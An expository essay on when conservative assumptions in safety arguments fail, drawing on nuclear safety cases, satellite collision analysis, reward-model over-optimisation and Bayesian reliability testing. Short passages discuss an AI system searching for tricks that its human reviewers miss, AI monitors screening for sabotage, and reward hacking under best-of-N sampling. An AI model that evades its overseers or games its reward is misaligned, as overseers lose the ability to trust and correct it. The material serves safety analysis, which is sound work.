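# When conservative assumptions stop being conservative in AI safety arguments

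## What makes an assumption conservative

A safety argument is a reasoned case, with evidence, that the risk from a system is below a stated level. Engineers call a full written one a safety case. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask AI developers to estimate the probability that their systems cause a catastrophe during a set period of use, and to show that it is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a threshold-based argument.

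AI developers do not yet argue this strictly. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic called its assessment of sabotage by its own models a "risk report" because it was not claiming to have reached a level of risk fixed in advance. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk in question was very low.

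An AI safety argument needs numbers that nobody has, such as how capable a model will become once users build better tools around it, or how many users will try to misuse it. The usual remedy is to assume a pessimistic value, calculate the risk from it, and claim that the real risk can be no higher. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI adopted such an assumption in December 2025 and would plan its safeguards as if new models could pose a "High" risk.

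*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, must bound the worst outcomes rather than rely on averages, because most of the harm comes from rare cases, tests sample those cases sparsely, and part of the danger comes from adversaries. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the UK nuclear industry, lists convenience as well as uncertainty as a reason to make conservative assumptions. An analyst assessing a store full of sealed radioactive sources can treat every source as if it were the strongest and write one calculation instead of dozens.

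### The definition

Let $d$ be a design, $t$ a way the world might be, and $R(d, t)$ the risk of design $d$ when the world is $t$. Let $T$ be the set of all plausible $t$. An assumption $t^*$ is conservative for $d$ if

$$R(d, t^*) \ge R(d, t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T.$$

Nuclear engineers often use "conservative" in a weaker sense. In its glossary of risk terms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an analysis "conservative" if its assumptions make the outcome less favourable than the expected one, and "bounding" if they make it as bad as possible. For example, a conservative analysis sets the probability of an operator error to a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analysis sets it to 1.0. Under the definition in the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Glossary of terms*, a conservative result likewise only has to bound the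 best estimate. A reviewer who sees the word in a safety case should find out which sense the author means, because only the stricter one supports the claim that the real risk can be no higher.

The definition has $d$ on both sides of the inequality, so an assumption is conservative only for a particular design. Suppose a company does not know how capable a new AI model is and is considering three ways to get software written. The figures are invented and give the chance of a serious incident per year.

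| Design | Model is weak | Model is middling | Model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: the model writes and runs the code | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Monitor: the model screens code from another AI system for sabotage | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Staff: people do the work without the model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Assuming that the model is strong is conservative for the agent, because it gives the highest figure in the row, 0.9%. For the monitor, the same assumption gives the lowest figure, because a strong model catches more sabotage, and the true risk could be four times what the company calculated.

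Much of the theory of pessimism comes from research on machines that learn to act, where $d$ and $t$ are defined using a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models step-by-step decisions using the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a numerical score for each step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. For a coding agent, the state might be the contents of the files, an action might be a command, and the reward might be +1 for a passed test and −100 for a deleted database. The model accounts for a harm only if someone included it in the reward. The policy is $d$, and the unknown chances and rewards are $t$. In a robust MDP, the analyst assumes the chances take their worst values within a stated range.

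A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible values of $t$ before seeing test results. Under a prior $p$, the risk is the average $\sum_t p(t)\,R(d,t)$, and a prior is conservative if it makes this average at least as high as any other plausible prior would. Which prior is conservative still depends on the design. Equal probabilities for the three levels of capability give the agent a risk of about 0.47% and the monitor about 0.43%. Moving probability from "weak" to "strong" raises the agent's risk and lowers the monitor's.

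### Four conditions

A pessimistic assumption puts a ceiling on the real risk when all of these hold:

1. The risk is worst where the assumption puts it.
2. The truth lies inside the range that the analyst considered.
3. The other assumptions in the argument do not change which case is worst.
4. The design or decision that people choose because of the assumption does not create a new risk.

If $t^*$ gives the highest risk in $T$, and the true $t$ belongs to $T$, then $R(d, t^*)$ is at least as high as the true risk. Conditions 1 and 2 are enough to guarantee this as long as $R$ is right and $d$ stays the same. The other two conditions are needed because, in practice, $R$ may be wrong and $d$ may change.

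Authors often take for granted that they know where the risk is worst. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper on verifying AI systems, makes it a core assumption that the risk of catastrophe never falls as a system's alignment error grows, and describes this as standard in safety-critical engineering. That may well be true of alignment error, but a safety argument still needs a reason, based on the particular system, to think that risk moves in the assumed direction. Someone who had looked only at agents, for example, would have assumed the wrong direction for the monitor in the table.

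Whether the true value lies inside the range is harder to establish, because the range usually comes from past observations. The Safety Directors Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. Their mean activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second), and 99% of them were at or below 3.4. The most active consignment to date measured 29, so an analyst who took 3.4 as the pessimistic value would have underestimated it, even though 3.4 is eleven times the mean. Further sampling could find a consignment above 29. AI testers have the same problem, because the worst misuse they find may not be the worst a user could achieve with the model. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team, the testers who try to make the system do harm, is unlikely to think of every strategy and will probably not find the best supporting software for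 a given task.

The third condition is that an assumption must remain the worst case when other inputs change with it. Suppose an analyst assumes ten sabotage attempts a year, though one is also plausible, and that human reviewers catch 90% of attempts. Assuming ten is then the worse case, with one expected success a year compared with 0.1 for a single attempt. Now suppose reviewers stay alert and catch 99% of attempts when sabotage is frequent, but catch only half when it is rare. Ten attempts then give 0.1 expected successes a year and a single attempt gives 0.5, so assuming ten is no longer conservative. An analyst who varied each input separately, holding the rest at their usual values, would miss this.

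A plant that processed self-heating radioactive liquor illustrates the fourth condition. Its designers assumed the highest heat load and fitted a tank with four cooling coils, apparently with little thought for overcooling. In operation the tank ran too cold, so the operators shut off two coils, ran the other two at low flow, and wrote an instruction for bringing an idle coil back into use. According to the Safety Directors Forum, nobody considered that an idle coil might leak and fill with liquor, which would flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A periodic review later found the fault, and the operators withdrew the instruction. No unusual doses occurred. The heat assumption was conservative about overheating, but it also changed how the plant was built and run, and those changes needed their own analysis.

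### False bounds and over-cautious bounds

A pessimistic assumption can fail in two ways, which need opposite fixes. The bound it places on risk may be false, meaning the real risk can exceed it. Or the bound may be true but so loose that it leads to a worse decision, in which case the assumption is over-cautious.

The invented table contains both. Suppose the company assumes the model is strong when it is actually weak. If the company compares all three designs, it picks the monitor, which has a calculated risk of 0.2%. The actual risk is 0.8%, the highest of the three, so the calculated bound was false. If the only choice is between the agent and the staff, the company calculates a risk of 0.9% for the agent and 0.5% for the staff, and keeps the staff. Both figures are true bounds and the calculation contains no errors, but the agent's actual risk would have been 0.1%, so the company has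 accepted five times the risk it needed to.

The nuclear guide describes real cases of the over-cautious kind. Planners at one store believed they needed a robot to move packages because they had reasoned from the package with the highest dose rate. But workers' average doses depend on the average package, and the whole distribution showed that people could move the packages safely by hand. The move was part of a security improvement, which was completed significantly earlier than it would have been with a robot. The guide also warns that overly pessimistic accident analyses can lead to extra inspection and maintenance, which expose workers to radiation year after year. Without the pessimism, the analysis may show that total risk is higher with the extra work than without it. Violating the fourth condition can produce either failure here. If the analyst leaves the maintenance doses out of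 the sum, the claimed bound on total risk may be false. If the analyst bounds those doses correctly but compares the options using an inflated accident risk, the bound is true but the choice may still be bad.

Overestimating a risk does no harm by itself. An assessment can treat every sealed radioactive source in the store as if it were as strong as the strongest one, as long as nobody has to buy shielding based on that assumption.

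Each failure needs a different test. To show that a bound is false, a reviewer only has to find one plausible $t$ at which the risk is higher than the claimed figure. To show that a bound is over-cautious, the reviewer has to work out the risk of each option on realistic assumptions and see whether the preferred option changes. Realistic figures can be hard to get. One nuclear operator in the guide routinely produced worst-case and best-estimate figures for internal radiation doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. Reviewers found so many cautious assumptions in the "best estimate" that they thought it suitable as the conservative figure.

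### Reasons for thinking about the worst case

People who work on AI alignment also assume the worst for reasons that have little to do with bounding a risk. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguished six of these reasons after noticing that he had been confusing two of them. He credits Mary Phuong with suggesting two questions for sorting them: when should we believe that things will go badly, and when should we merely focus our effort on the scenarios where they do?

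If an AI system is optimising against its overseers, that is a reason to believe a pessimistic assumption. When a system with hostile aims proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden tricks, the system will probably find a trick that they miss. Harmful actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, but this is not reassuring because the system is searching for them. Anyone who finds the worry far-fetched has to argue that the system is not searching, or that harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find. Safety tests in which evaluators treat the model as an enemy are based on this reasoning. Of the six reasons, it comes closest to justifying a worst-case assumption in a safety argument.

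Shlegeris had confused the need to plan against an adversary with the claim that most possible outcomes are bad. Some researchers hold that most of the policies a training process could arrive at are misaligned. But training does not search for a misaligned policy, and he points out that if half of the policies it might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%. The risk from training depends on how common dangerous policies are, whereas an adversary can exploit any gap, however rare. The claim that most policies are misaligned therefore supports an estimate of actual risk, which people can dispute with evidence about the distribution of policies. Writing "assume the policy is misaligned" instead turns that estimate into a worst case without saying why.

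The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans, also affects what we should believe. Shlegeris mentions it in one sentence and credits the point to Ryan Greenblatt. It is a reason to raise an estimate by an amount that depends on how wrong similar estimates have been, but it doesn't imply any particular upper limit.

Many unlikely failure modes fall on both sides of Phuong's division. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to infiltrate the staff who label training data and poison it, but he can imagine a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent chance of 0.1%, the chance that at least one occurred would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%; at 1% each it would be about 63%. A safety argument may use this combined probability if someone has defended the individual probabilities. Assuming that the terrorist in particular will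 succeed serves only to make sure that someone works on that problem.

Where effort matters most is a separate question from how high the risk is. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of progress minus difficulty. The slope of that curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of disaster. This equals 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. On this model, researchers should work on worlds that are worse than they expect if they think disaster is unlikely, and better than they expect if they think it is likely. Because the direction depends on the researcher's starting estimate, the argument cannot supply a conservative value for an assumption. Even as advice on where to work, it is incomplete, because it leaves out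 how many people already work on each kind of world.

The last reason to make a pessimistic assumption is to find a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody is listening, because a scheme that is secure against an eavesdropper is also secure when there isn't one. Such an assumption would be a poor forecast, but it can still support a claim about risk if the developer deploys the method and it works at least as well in milder situations. The second condition holds for encryption, but somebody has to check whether it holds for an AI system.

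## Checking whether risk rises steadily with the assumption

Bounding a risk by setting a quantity to its pessimistic extreme assumes that the risk is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the quantity increases. If the risk peaks inside the range, the values at both ends understate the maximum, and the claimed bound is false. Satellite operators have known of such a case for about twenty years, and it is simple enough to work through in full.

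### Why bad data make a satellite look safe

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, analysts estimate how far apart they will be at the closest point. Let $R$ be the satellites' combined radius, $D$ the estimated miss distance, and $S$ the uncertainty in their relative position (a standard deviation, assumed equal in every direction). The satellites collide if the true distance is less than $R$. Analysts centre a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, on the estimated position and calculate how much of it falls inside a circle of radius $R$. When $S$ and $D$ are well above $R$, the density hardly varies across the circle, so the probability is roughly the density there times the circle's area:

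$$P \approx \frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2} \times \pi R^2 = \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

Raising $S$ extends the distribution further towards the circle, which raises $P$, but also spreads it more thinly, which lowers $P$. The second effect is larger once $S$ exceeds $D/\sqrt{2}$, where $P$ peaks at about $0.37\,(R/D)^2$. For $D/R = 5$, $P$ peaks at about 0.015 when $S/R$ is about 3.5, and falls to about 0.0002 by $S/R = 50$. An analyst who did not know $S$ and chose $S/R = 50 $ as a cautious assumption would understate the peak by a factor of more than seventy.

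Engineers call this probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that it is a symptom of a worse problem. Even when the best estimate is a direct hit ($D = 0$), $P$ is only about $R^2/2S^2$, which is 0.005 at $S/R = 10$. At that ratio, the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss whatever the tracking data show. Ratios above 10 are normal, because satellites are metres across and errors in their predicted positions usually run to hundreds of metres.

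They then asked how often an alarm would catch a real collision. If the satellites are heading for a direct hit, the estimated distance differs from zero only because of measurement error, and $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An alarm that sounds when $P$ exceeds a threshold $a$ therefore misses a share $2a(S/R)^2$ of direct hits. With the threshold of 0.00044 that a NASA team used at the time, the alarm catches 91% of direct hits when $S/R$ is 10, 65% when it is 20, and none when it is above about 34.

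Balch and colleagues call this false confidence, meaning that the method reliably gives a high probability to a statement, here "no collision", whether or not it is true. They trace it to the rule that probabilities add up to one. An analyst with poor data has no grounds for believing in a collision, but any probability not assigned to "collision" automatically goes to "no collision". The calculation would be right if the randomness were in the satellite's path, since a large random push from a faulty thruster does make a collision less likely. Tracking the satellite with a worse radar doesn't change its path.

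Their false confidence theorem applies to any method that turns data into a bounded probability density for a continuous unknown. For every such method, there is a false statement that gets at least 99% probability in at least 99% of repeated data sets, and the same holds for any figures short of 100%. The proof uses a neighbourhood around the true value so small that it almost always gets less than 1% of the probability. The statement "The value lies outside this neighbourhood" is then false but almost always gets more than 99%. The theorem establishes only that such statements exist, so someone still has to check whether the statement that matters in practice is one of them, as the alarm calculation does for satellites.

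Their remedy starts with a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position in a stated share of repeated measurements. The operator manoeuvres whenever the two regions come within $R$ of each other. If each region fails to contain its satellite with probability at most $\alpha$, the chance that at least one fails is at most $2\alpha$, even if the errors are related. A collision can happen without triggering a manoeuvre only when at least one region has failed. Regions four standard deviations wide in each direction cap the collision rate at 0.227% of close approaches. For a given estimated distance, worse data enlarge the regions, which can only make an alarm more likely.

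The cap depends on tracking errors being roughly normal and unbiased, which they may not be when predictions are made too far ahead or from too few measurements. If the cap does hold, it is loose, because it would apply even if every close approach were on a collision course.

### Whether the low probability is a mistake

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree that the usual calculation misleads, but they think a different kind of distribution can fix it. A confidence distribution spreads 100% over the possible distances, as a Bayesian calculation does, but statisticians build it so that its 95% intervals, for example, contain the true distance 95% of the time. The usual calculation converts a distribution over positions into one over distances. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder instead start from how the measured distance would vary for each possible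 true distance, which accounts for the fact that noise tends to make two objects look further apart than they are.

They simulated satellites that only just collide, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99, and drew 100,000 data sets at each noise level. As the noise grew, the usual method more often gave over 95% confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution did so in only 5% of the data sets. Their formula, applied to $D/R = 5$, gives the right-hand column below.

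| Uncertainty, $S/R$ | Usual probability of collision | Confidence in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 3.5 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.995 |
| 160 | 0.00002 | 0.9995 |

A figure near 1 in that column means only that the data cannot rule out a collision. Balch and colleagues maintain that confidence distributions also suffer from false confidence. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Cunen and colleagues limit their claim to statements about intervals. "The distance is less than $R$" is such a statement, so their method is safe for assessing a collision.

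Presuming a collision can also greatly increase the number of alarms. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, applied a related test to about 75,000 close approaches recorded by NASA. The usual rule, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, flagged 315 of them. A rule that presumed a collision unless the data rejected it at the same threshold flagged 11,576. Relaxing the test's threshold to 1 in 10 cut that number to 5,246, but the relaxed rule did not flag 79 of the original 315. The records contain no collisions, so we can't tell from them which of the disputed alarms were right.

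Some Bayesians see nothing to fix. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, one reader argued that an analyst who knows nothing about two satellites should give a low probability to their colliding, because collisions between any two satellites are rare. Another compared this to a lottery, where someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's numbers can still safely predict that their ticket will lose. On this view, the theorem's proof is no more paradoxical than drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, everyone would have bet on the bullet landing outside it.

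The Bayesians are right about how likely the collision is, and a safety argument about average risk per close approach could use their figure if the prior matched the real frequency of collisions. Balch and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon have such a prior for individual close approaches. The low probability is much less useful to an operator who claims that the alarm would detect a collision, because the alarm detects a smaller share of collisions as the data get worse.

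### What NASA's analysts do

In its collision-avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) recommends the usual probability as the main measure of risk and tells operators to act when it exceeds 1 in 10,000. By the formula above, this threshold misses 2% of direct hits at $S/R = 10$, half at 50, and all of them above about 71. The handbook lists the method of Balch and colleagues among more conservative options and encourages operators to use one if it suits their attitude to risk.

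NASA's analysts know about dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nothing has shown that they are far apart. The analysts label a low collision probability "safe" when uncertainty is small, but "no conclusion" when uncertainty is past the level where the calculated probability peaks. The operator does nothing in either case, because NASA presumes a miss unless good evidence points to a collision.

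They defend this presumption on the grounds that manoeuvres carry risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt the satellite's work. They also estimate that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, a risk that every operator already accepts. Balch and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an ill-advised tolerance of blind risk. The argument from small debris is weak on its own, because an unavoidable risk doesn't justify ignoring an avoidable one. Its strength depends on how serious the drawbacks of manoeuvring are, which the analysts have measured.

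One alternative, the maximum-probability rule, is to vary $S$ while holding $D$ fixed and act on the highest resulting probability. Another, the overlap rule, is to act whenever the region of uncertainty overlaps the circle of radius $R$. On about 11,000 close approaches involving twelve NASA spacecraft, decisions made one day ahead led to 33 manoeuvres under the usual rule, 75 under the maximum-probability rule and 335 under the overlap rule. Hejduk and colleagues thought even doubling the number of manoeuvres would become unworkable once a new radar began to track smaller debris.

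Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, were less worried about the maximum-probability rule after examining records up to the end of 2023. At altitudes of 600 to 800 km, for decisions made half a day ahead, about one event a year per spacecraft required action under the usual rule. The maximum-probability rule added about one more, while the overlap rule required action on about 75. At 350 to 500 km, the usual rule required action on about eight, the maximum-probability rule added four, and the overlap rule required action on 248. The overlap rule offers the strongest guarantee, but these figures suggest that it is too cautious for most missions. The maximum-probability rule is practical at these rates.

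### Optimising against a reward model

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide how hard to optimise a model. Many use a reward model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest method, a language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. As $N$ grows, the winning score can only rise. But a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates, and the system will pick it. True quality therefore tends to rise at first and then fall. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation or reward hacking.

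Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against a separate proxy. They fitted curves for the gold score as the model moved away from its starting behaviour, measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model itself to score highly, the curve was

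$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is now the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting score at $e$ times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. Larger language models over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. Penalising distance from the starting model, a common precaution, gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance.

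Later work found similar behaviour with other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to results from methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law, which also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

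A theoretical result shows how bad a large $N$ can be. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, constructed a problem in which best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least

$$(1 - e^{-3})\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{32}\,N\,\varepsilon^2} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. With an error of 0.1, the minimum loss is about 0.07 at $N = 16$ and 0.27 at $N = 256$. Their pessimistic variant re-weights the candidates instead of always taking the top one, so that an extreme score, which may be an error, counts for less. They proved that its performance does not degrade as $N$ grows.

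Researchers have since questioned whether that much pessimism is always right. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) compared several methods with $N$ from 1 to 1,024 and proposed one that is pessimistic when extreme scores are common but relies more on high scores when they are rare. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured performance by win rate, which is how often one method's answer beats another's, instead of average true reward. They proved that earlier approaches are suboptimal on this measure and proposed a variant of best-of-N that removes reward hacking while keeping the best achievable performance. Combining several reward models is another defence against reward hacking.

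For a developer choosing $N$, the cautious setting is therefore between the extremes. With $N = 1$, the system gets no benefit from the reward model, which matters if the reward model is there to screen out harmful answers. With a very large $N$, the system selects for the reward model's mistakes. The risk is lowest at an intermediate value, unlike a satellite's collision probability, which peaks at one. An analyst who doesn't know how hard a developer will optimise has to calculate the risk at both extremes, because the worst case is at one or the other.

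Finding the $N$ at the low point requires evidence of answer quality other than the reward model's score. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), that score kept rising with $N$ while accuracy peaked and then fell.

### Testing a stated assumption

*The Alignment Trap* assumes monotone risk (A3): "A higher error rate cannot lead to a lower risk." We can test this using the paper's definitions of alignment error, which is the share of inputs on which a system does any harm, and catastrophe, which is harm above a critical threshold.

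Suppose one system gives mildly harmful answers to 5% of inputs and never causes a catastrophe, while another gives catastrophic answers to 0.1% of inputs and is harmless on the rest. The first system has fifty times the alignment error but no risk of catastrophe, so A3 is false as a comparison between systems. A developer could move from the second system towards the first by training a model to refuse doubtful requests. The refusals would prevent catastrophic answers, but they would also raise the alignment error by harming some people who needed an answer.

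The paper uses monotone risk to prove that the permitted alignment error must shrink to zero as society tolerates less and less chance of catastrophe. But the mildly harmful system meets any limit on the chance of catastrophe with an error of 5%.

A narrower version of A3 holds. If one system makes all the harmful errors that another makes, with the same consequences, plus others, its risk of catastrophe cannot be lower. A3 is also true by definition if "error" means only catastrophic outputs, but then it doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes. Anyone who infers a low risk of catastrophe from a low overall error rate needs evidence about how severe the remaining errors are.

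### Sweeping the range

When nobody has shown that the risk is monotone, the remedy is to calculate it across the whole range:

1. Fix the design, the measure of risk and the plausible range of the uncertain quantity.
2. Calculate the risk at both ends and at many points between them. If the range covers several powers of ten, space the points by equal ratios.
3. Look for peaks and add points around each one. If there is a formula for the risk, find where its slope is zero.
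4. If the curve comes from experiments, measure the real outcome instead of a proxy, and repeat the tests until a peak would stand out from the noise.
5. Report the maximum and the value at which it occurs. If it is at an end, explain why the range stops there.

Checking only the ends of the range can miss a much higher risk between them. For $D/R = 5$, the collision probability is about 0.00001 at $S/R = 1$ and 0.00005 at $S/R = 100$, both below NASA's threshold, but it peaks between them at about 300 times the larger figure. A similar sweep over the number of tests would reveal a prior under which confidence falls as failure-free tests accumulate.

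A sweep over one input can still give a false bound if another input came from the same poor data. The maximum-probability rule holds the estimated distance $D$ fixed while it varies $S$, but Hejduk and colleagues note that new tracking data usually change both. Suppose two satellites are heading for a direct hit and $S/R = 100$. The peak probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if the estimated distance is less than about 61 combined radii. With errors this large, that happens about 17% of the time, so an operator who followed the rule would miss about 83% of such collisions.

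The analyst should therefore also calculate how often the decision rule would fail at each possible true value. For direct hits under the usual rule, the share missed is $2a(S/R)^2$ until it reaches 100%. This share never falls as the uncertainty $S$ grows, so the largest plausible $S$ is the conservative assumption for this measure of risk.

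## Choosing a pessimistic prior and reading test results against it

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails the next time it is needed. Engineers use it for equipment that stands idle until it has to act, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and it applies equally well to an AI monitor meant to catch a rare act of sabotage. An assessor estimates it by running many tests. Even a long run without a failure doesn't show that the probability is zero, so the assessor has to combine the results with a prior.

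Let $x$ be the probability of failure on demand, and suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the tests are independent, a system passes $n$ of them with probability $(1-x)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that $x$ is at most $b$ after $n$ clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, is

$$1-(1-b)^{n+1}.$$

For $b$ = 1 in 1,000, this reaches 99% at 4,602 clean tests.

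The uniform prior can be optimistic, even though on average it describes a system that fails half the time and before testing it gives the claim only a 0.1% chance of being true. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a related claim, that the system has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failing. The uniform prior also requires 4,602 clean tests for this claim. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of $x$ (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that) and allowed any distribution within each range. Under the worst such prior, the claim requires 46,861 clean tests. With other boundaries and longer runs of future demands, the requirement was between about 39,000 and 52,000.

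The worst prior under their formula puts nearly all its probability on systems that fail about 1 time in 4,200. These systems are just bad enough to violate the claim, yet about a third of them would pass all 4,602 tests. The uniform prior puts most of its probability on systems so bad that a handful of tests would expose them. Its average failure rate is very high, but it gives little weight to systems that are hard to catch by testing.

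### The lowest confidence that the stated beliefs allow

The method behind these figures is conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports. If $D$ is the set of all priors that fit those beliefs, the method reports

$$\inf_{p \in D} P_p(x \le b \mid n \text{ clean tests}),$$

the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

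An example in Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, has an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most 1 time in 100,000, and who wants confidence that it fails at most 1 time in 10,000. The worst prior treats the good systems as badly as the stated belief allows, by putting all 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where a system violates the target but has the best chance of passing. With $\theta = 0.75$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $b = 10^{-4}$, the confidence after $n$ independent clean tests is

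$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

It starts at 75% and reaches 99% after about 39,000 tests.

However, no single number is "just above 1 in 10,000". As the 25% moves closer to the target, the confidence keeps falling, but at exactly 1 in 10,000 the system meets the target and the confidence jumps to 100%. Salako and Muhammad note that the worst prior may therefore be infeasible: it can be the limit of priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, yet not fit them itself. The bound still holds, because no permitted prior gives less confidence and some come arbitrarily close to it. So a reviewer can't refute the figure by pointing out that nobody holds the worst prior.

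Salako and Muhammad also describe this kind of conservatism as relative, because the worst prior depends on the beliefs, the statistical model, the test results and the claim. An assessor who reuses a pessimistic prior for a different claim may get a false bound. A bound can also be true but useless. If the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges of $x$ and the system fails even once in testing, the guaranteed chance of trouble-free operation is zero, however many tests it passes. They defend this result by arguing that nothing the assessor knows rules out a terrible system. That is a good reason to gather more evidence before testing, but it doesn't help someone choose between two systems.

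### When clean tests lower confidence

All these figures assume independent tests. Tests may instead resemble one another so closely that a system which passes one will pass the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this using a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It adds to $x$ a second unknown, $\lambda$, the chance that a failure follows a failure. Tests are independent if $\lambda = x$. Results cluster if $\lambda$ is larger and tend to alternate if it is smaller. The chance of $n$ clean tests is

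$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With $\lambda = x$, the probability of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-x)^n$, as before. With $\lambda = 1$, it is $1-x$ for every $n$, because all the later results repeat the first. A system that fails 1 time in 100 then has a 99% chance of passing all of a million tests.

Salako and Zhao's target was a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, which assessors had used for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. They imagined three assessors, each with a prior from the Beta family, a standard set of curves for unknown probabilities. All three priors have an average of 1 in 10,000, but they differ in how likely the target is to be met. Each assessor is 90% sure that the tests are independent and gives 5% to clustering and 5% to alternation. These beliefs don't specify which systems have the correlated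 tests, so the method assigns the doubt in the way that gives the most pessimistic result.

Applying their formula to the three priors gives roughly these figures:

| Prior | Confidence before testing | Highest confidence with doubt | Clean tests at that point | Confidence there if tests are independent | Confidence with doubt after 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 59% | 76% | 20,000 | 91% | under 1% |
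| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 83% | 22,000 | 96% | 17% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 93% | 28,000 | 99.8% | 91% |

In every row, confidence rises, peaks and then falls, while confidence calculated assuming independence keeps rising towards certainty. Salako and Zhao proved that conservative confidence tends to zero under any continuous prior if the assessor gives clustering any nonzero probability. If the assessor gives it none, confidence tends to 100%. Doubt about alternation makes no visible difference, since a system whose failures alternate with successes would soon have failed.

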